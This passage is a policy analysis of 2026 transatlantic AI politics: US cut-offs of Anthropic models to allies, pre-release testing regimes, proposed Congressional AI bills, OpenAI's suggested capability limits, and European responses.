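Carney's wider trade goal, to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, shows how long diversification takes. If those countries now buy 30% of Canada's exports and sales to the United States stay the same, the United States would still buy about 54% after the doubling.

NATO was among the users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June, according to The Next Web, and by November it was using OpenAI's cybersecurity models heavily. Turning to another American supplier protects NATO if the US government has a dispute with one company, but not if the government restricts them all. Wider restrictions are a real risk, because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

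### Did Britain's restraint pay off?

Britain had the most to lose from a quarrel, because its AI Security Institute depends on American labs for early access to their models. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the institute test it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a lab had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. The British government still avoided criticising the company, saying only that the institute worked closely with companies "including Anthropic".

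Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more of this, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on the UK's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one model, since the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. But British officials had avoided a public quarrel over the ban and still lost some of their privileged access within three months.

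### Can an ally join both American and Chinese initiatives?

The June order mainly raised fears of abandonment, while a leaked draft letter from the State Department raised fears of entrapment in August. Washington planned to tell 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

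The letter was about Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the draft describes joining as "a commitment" and not merely "a membership subscription". China had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. Of the roughly two dozen countries in Pax Silica, only Kazakhstan also belonged to the Chinese organization.

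The allies therefore didn't have to leave anything, and they had little reason to argue in public over a leaked draft. Nine countries signed a further declaration with the United States in November, so the threat evidently didn't put off every partner. But staying out of a new Chinese organisation is a weak test of loyalty, because a European government gives up very little by doing so.

Washington's partners would find a stricter version of the same policy much harder to accept. If Washington asked them to stop using Chinese open-weight models, they would lose their best fallback in a cut-off and depend more on the country that cut them off in June.

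### What does the United States need from Europe?

American AI companies depend on chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company. In the clearest case of entrapment so far, the Dutch government restricted sales of ASML's advanced machines to China after American pressure, although China is one of the company's largest markets.

In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study, Giambertoni (2026) calls those controls necessary but warns that lost sales put pressure on research that also benefits American AI hardware. The study considers four futures, which differ in how open advanced models are and in whether general-purpose or specialised AI makes most of the money. Giambertoni finds two kinds of cooperation worthwhile in all four: securing the supply of lithography machines like ASML's, and making each side's AI tests and standards compatible. She describes European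 suspicion of dependence as a "legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry."

ASML gives Washington a good reason to consult the Dutch, but it would be a poor way for them to put pressure on the United States, partly because it would work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling new machines, chipmakers could go on using the ones they have. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would hurt sooner, because the machines need regular servicing, but it would still take far longer than the few hours Anthropic needed to switch off its models. The damage would also fall first on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which Europeans would not want to punish. And the United States could retaliate by withholding American parts for the machines, or by threatening to withdraw something much more important, such as its protection.

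Shamir is among those who want Europe to gain leverage by hosting more of the American labs' data centres. The labs also earn money from European customers and benefit from British testing. A lab that needed Europe would lobby harder against a US ban on serving it, but would still have to obey one, because American law applies to the company wherever its servers are. Europe could make a cut-off more expensive for the United States, but the US government would still decide whether to impose it.

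### Which prediction fits which ally?

| Ally | Response to the June order | Later action | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sought an exemption and avoided criticism | Kept its existing investment plans | Stay close to Washington |
| France | Criticised the order and asked for access | Promised more money for French AI | Seek alternatives |
| Canada | Blamed overreliance and not Washington | Sought closer digital ties with the EU | Seek alternatives |
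| European Commission | Objected to discrimination but praised American safety efforts | Planned for access to foreign models and more European capacity | Both |
| NATO | Avoided discussing suppliers | Used OpenAI's models | Stay close to Washington |

France is the easiest case to explain. It has its own nuclear weapons and the EU's best AI lab, so it risks less by criticising Washington. It has also valued independence from the United States since the 1960s, so it would probably have responded in much the same way even if both theories were wrong.

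Canada is more surprising, because it depends on the United States for trade and defence more than almost any other ally. Snyder's theory can still explain this, because an ally has less reason to fear abandonment if its patron must defend it anyway. Russian missiles aimed at American cities could fly over Canada, so the United States has its own reason to defend it. The United States is also putting economic pressure on Canada, which makes relying on American AI look worse.

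Britain has its own nuclear weapons too, but it relies on American help to maintain them and on unusually close intelligence ties with the United States. Its public treatment of Washington fits the prediction that it would stay close, but its AI policy fits less well. By November Andy Burnham was proposing international limits that the Trump administration seems unlikely to accept.

Dependence appears to affect what allies say about the United States more than what they say about AI. The Baltic states are among the most exposed allies, but they did not move towards Washington's position on autonomous weapons. They stopped abstaining on the UN resolution in 2025, just as the United States began to oppose it.

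## Is the divide overstated?

Europeans issued some of the most urgent recent warnings about AGI, and some of the strictest proposals for controlling frontier AI came from Washington. Official strategies contain little of either. Most of the evidence against a clear divide comes from think tanks, legislators, companies and voters, who have less power than governments but may influence future policy.

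### Which Europeans take AGI seriously?

In a December 2025 study for RAND's European branch and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Negele and colleagues argue that the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040 is plausible enough for Europe to plan for, though they don't claim to know it will happen. They find that, for the most part, European officials don't understand frontier AI, Europe lacks assets to compete or bargain with, and its strategies don't fit together.

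They criticize the strategies for having nobody in charge. The Commission spreads its AI plans over several departments, and decisions on tax and the EU budget need every government's consent. The plans are also small. The five gigafactories planned at the time would have had about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to own well over a million by the end of 2025.

Negele and colleagues propose an "AGI Preparedness Report", not a European race to AGI. They want the Commission president to order the report, and someone with political standing and technical credibility to lead it and finish it within about six months. It would cover how Europe can profit from AGI and stay sovereign, how European institutions and societies should prepare, and how Europe can help keep the world stable.

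A report is an odd response to an emergency, as the study partly concedes. The proposed report is modelled on Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, and a year after Draghi's came out, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. The study's defence is that Europe may get only a few attempts, and that hundreds of billions spent on the wrong data centres would be hard to recover. That is reasonable, but even a report begun on the day the study appeared would have been due in mid-June 2026, a few days after the US government's order made Anthropic switch off Fable 5.

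A more dramatic warning, *Europe 2031*, came out on 11 June, the day before that order. It is an 18,000-word story by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. In Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), hackers use an open-weight model in 2027 to attack organisations that had switched to weaker European AI for their defences. Two years later the United States rations frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier, and in 2031 it demands control of ASML.

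The writers say the story is not a prediction. They sound much like Leopold Aschenbrenner on the speed and importance of AI, and they call Europe's current response "ten to a hundred times too small". But they think Europe is unlikely to catch up in large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. They would rather Europe host tens of gigawatts of data centres with American partners in return for guaranteed access, form a coalition with countries such as Canada and Japan, and build on its strength in robotics.

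Europe 2031 (2026) accepts most of what Silicon Valley expects from AI, but it also says that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and it strongly supports the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A European can therefore share most of Silicon Valley's expectations without concluding that speed matters more than caution.

Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both the study and the scenario, so the two are not independent evidence. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that the scenario became the talk of Brussels technology circles, but people in those circles were the most likely to agree with it already. Its writers would also insist that the divide is real, because their main complaint is that most of Europe has not understood what is coming.

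### Has the EU copied the American plan?

PISM, a Polish institute, argues that the EU's 2025 AI strategy "largely replicates the American model", despite its talk of European values. According to PISM, both sides are building huge data centres for general-purpose models, hoping that scale will produce AGI, and the EU has partly accepted the American view that regulation threatens innovation.

The EU's AI factories are evidence that the divide is overstated. The European Commission meant them to serve particular industries, but of 13 that the think tank Interface examined, nine worked on at least five sectors. Only one, HammerHAI, focused on the industries of its own region, such as carmaking in Stuttgart. The rest mostly offer computing power for any purpose, which is closer to the American approach.

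The argument is about half right. The United States and its allies are building the same things, but that alone doesn't show that they share a goal, because a carmaker or a hospital can use a data centre whether or not anyone reaches AGI. PISM also describes the Trump administration as racing to be first to AGI, although the White House's own plan focuses on winning users.

PISM is more persuasive about the side effects. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and if Europe generates it from imported gas, much of that gas will probably come from the United States. An American policy that the EU copied to become less dependent on the United States would then lead it to buy more American fuel.

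### How far has Washington turned towards testing?

The Trump administration spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, then changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, as Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The White House gave officials 60 days to design a procedure that works roughly as follows:

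1. Officials run classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly bars using it to create a mandatory licence. The order still promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance".

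The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed, fearing it would make American companies less competitive. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, says the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The shorter review delays labs much less but gives testers a third of the time.

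The policy has hardened since, and JD Vance's speech in Paris is a poor guide to it. Ten days after issuing an order that ruled out licences for new models, the administration used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill that requires government approval for new models as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

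American testing may not reassure the allies, however, because the June order gives Washington a say in which trusted partners receive a new model early. A French official may welcome the tests and still object that another government helps decide when France gets the model.

### What would the three bills require?

Some members of Congress want to go further. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

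| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended harm to others, limits on the pace of progress |

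The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In practice, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. The EU's AI Act has no comparable limit on the pace of progress, so the strictest rule now under discussion on either side of the Atlantic is probably American.

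Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost at once. If the trend METR measured continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

Republican support is also limited. In July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explained. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

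Concern about AI is broader than these sponsors suggest. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day a coalition of American groups, including the advocacy group ARI, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories were as different as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

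### Would the labs limit themselves?

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. This differs greatly from the company's 2025 request for help in beating authoritarian AI.

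Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, after its initial training, about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

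OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Labs would have to measure perplexity very precisely for a limit on it to be useful.

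Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections. Each lab measures its loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A limit on initial training would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward a model for good outputs. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous. A lab could obey the limit and still build a much more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

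Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. The OpenAI essays name no outside verifier or government overseer. They do show some willingness to put caution ahead of competition, since Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September and that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

The companies are less enthusiastic about rules that others write. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A limit that only American labs observed also might not last. Chinese labs could reach it within a few months, and the US government would then have to decide whether to let them pass it.

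### Are Americans keener on AI than Europeans?

Polls suggest that Americans are, if anything, more worried about AI than people in allied countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans and 28,000 people in 24 other countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of the Americans were more concerned than excited. Italy matched that share, and no country exceeded it. The median across all 25 countries was 34%.

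American voters are more uneasy about AI than most of the Europeans their government accuses of being too cautious. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 53% trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States.

The question was about daily life, though, and someone who dislikes chatbots may still want the army to have better AI than China's. The survey also predates Mythos and the incidents of 2026. More recent American evidence points the same way. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents oppose data centres near their homes, according to GMF's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*, and legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to pause construction.

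Local opposition can stop a data centre in Virginia, but it has had little effect on how Washington describes AI to the world, since voters do not decide how the United States votes at the UN.

### What do the two sides still do together?

The United States never left the international network of government AI testing institutes, which it helped to create under Joe Biden. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts eight other member countries and the EU. The network works on the science of evaluation, which in practice means getting testers in different countries to measure the same thing the same way. Britain, Canada and France belong to it, but Germany had not joined by late 2025.

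The network can't approve or block a model, so American membership barely constrains the administration. It is still useful, because the Paris Call and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact both depend on tests that governments can trust.

Similar laws may bring the two sides closer than joint meetings do. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has a nearly identical law. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice, which also covers assessing serious risks. A lab that has written a safety framework for California has already done much of the work needed to follow the EU code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has fought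 state regulation.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about wording. In March 2025 an American standards agency told its partner scientists to stop mentioning "AI safety". GMF advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children instead. This advice is sensible, and it would be unlikely to work if the Americans objected to the substance as well as the wording.

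### Does the divide run between countries or within them?

Whether the divide is overstated depends on the subject. People disagree about whether governments should test frontier models before release at least as much within countries as between them. A group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants mandatory testing and government approval for potentially dangerous models, according to GMF. Its position is closer to that of many officials in Brussels than to the White House's. The Democratic governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania have embraced AI as a way to compete with China, while Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, has called for a moratorium on data centres.

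Europeans are divided too. PISM wants the EU to give up on AGI, *Europe 2031* treats advanced AI as the most important fact of the decade, and the heads of more than 40 companies have asked Brussels to delay its own rules.

Dependence divides the countries much more clearly. Americans of any party can lose access to a model, as they did in June, but they elect the government that takes it away, and Canadians do not. The three bills would not change this, because each gives the power to block models to the American Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A stricter American regulator might use that power more carefully, but Canadians and Europeans would still have no vote in electing the government that holds it.

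The division over military AI is also mainly between governments. Voters, labs and legislators may all want more testing, but Pete Hegseth's memo remains Pentagon policy, and bills that work through the Commerce Department would probably not affect his "any lawful use" contracts. Apart from the members of Congress who write the annual defence act, the allies have few American partners who could change this policy.

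### What can a Democratic Congress change?

Those members will soon have new leaders. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas, decide which AI bills get a vote and add conditions to the defence act, which Congress used to create the Pentagon's committee on AGI. That committee's report is due on 31 January, so the new majority will receive it.

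Passing a separate AI law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many more Republicans than the one who supports the SAFE AI Act. Trump might sign a milder bill, since his administration already asks labs for much of what the sponsors want, but he has so far preferred arrangements he can change himself.

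Congress also has little control over the choices that most visibly separated Washington from its allies after January 2025. The president decides whether to sign a declaration, how to vote at the UN and whether to negotiate a treaty. Congress could narrow the export control powers used in June, but that too would need Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority.

A Democratic majority would not necessarily want to drop the race with China. Biden's memorandum started from the need to lead the world in AI. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, over chips that had allegedly been diverted to China. Many American politicians now want both stricter rules for the labs and stricter controls on China. This combination fits neither side of the usual transatlantic contrast.

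Time is also short. If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would not take effect until January 2029, the month he leaves office.
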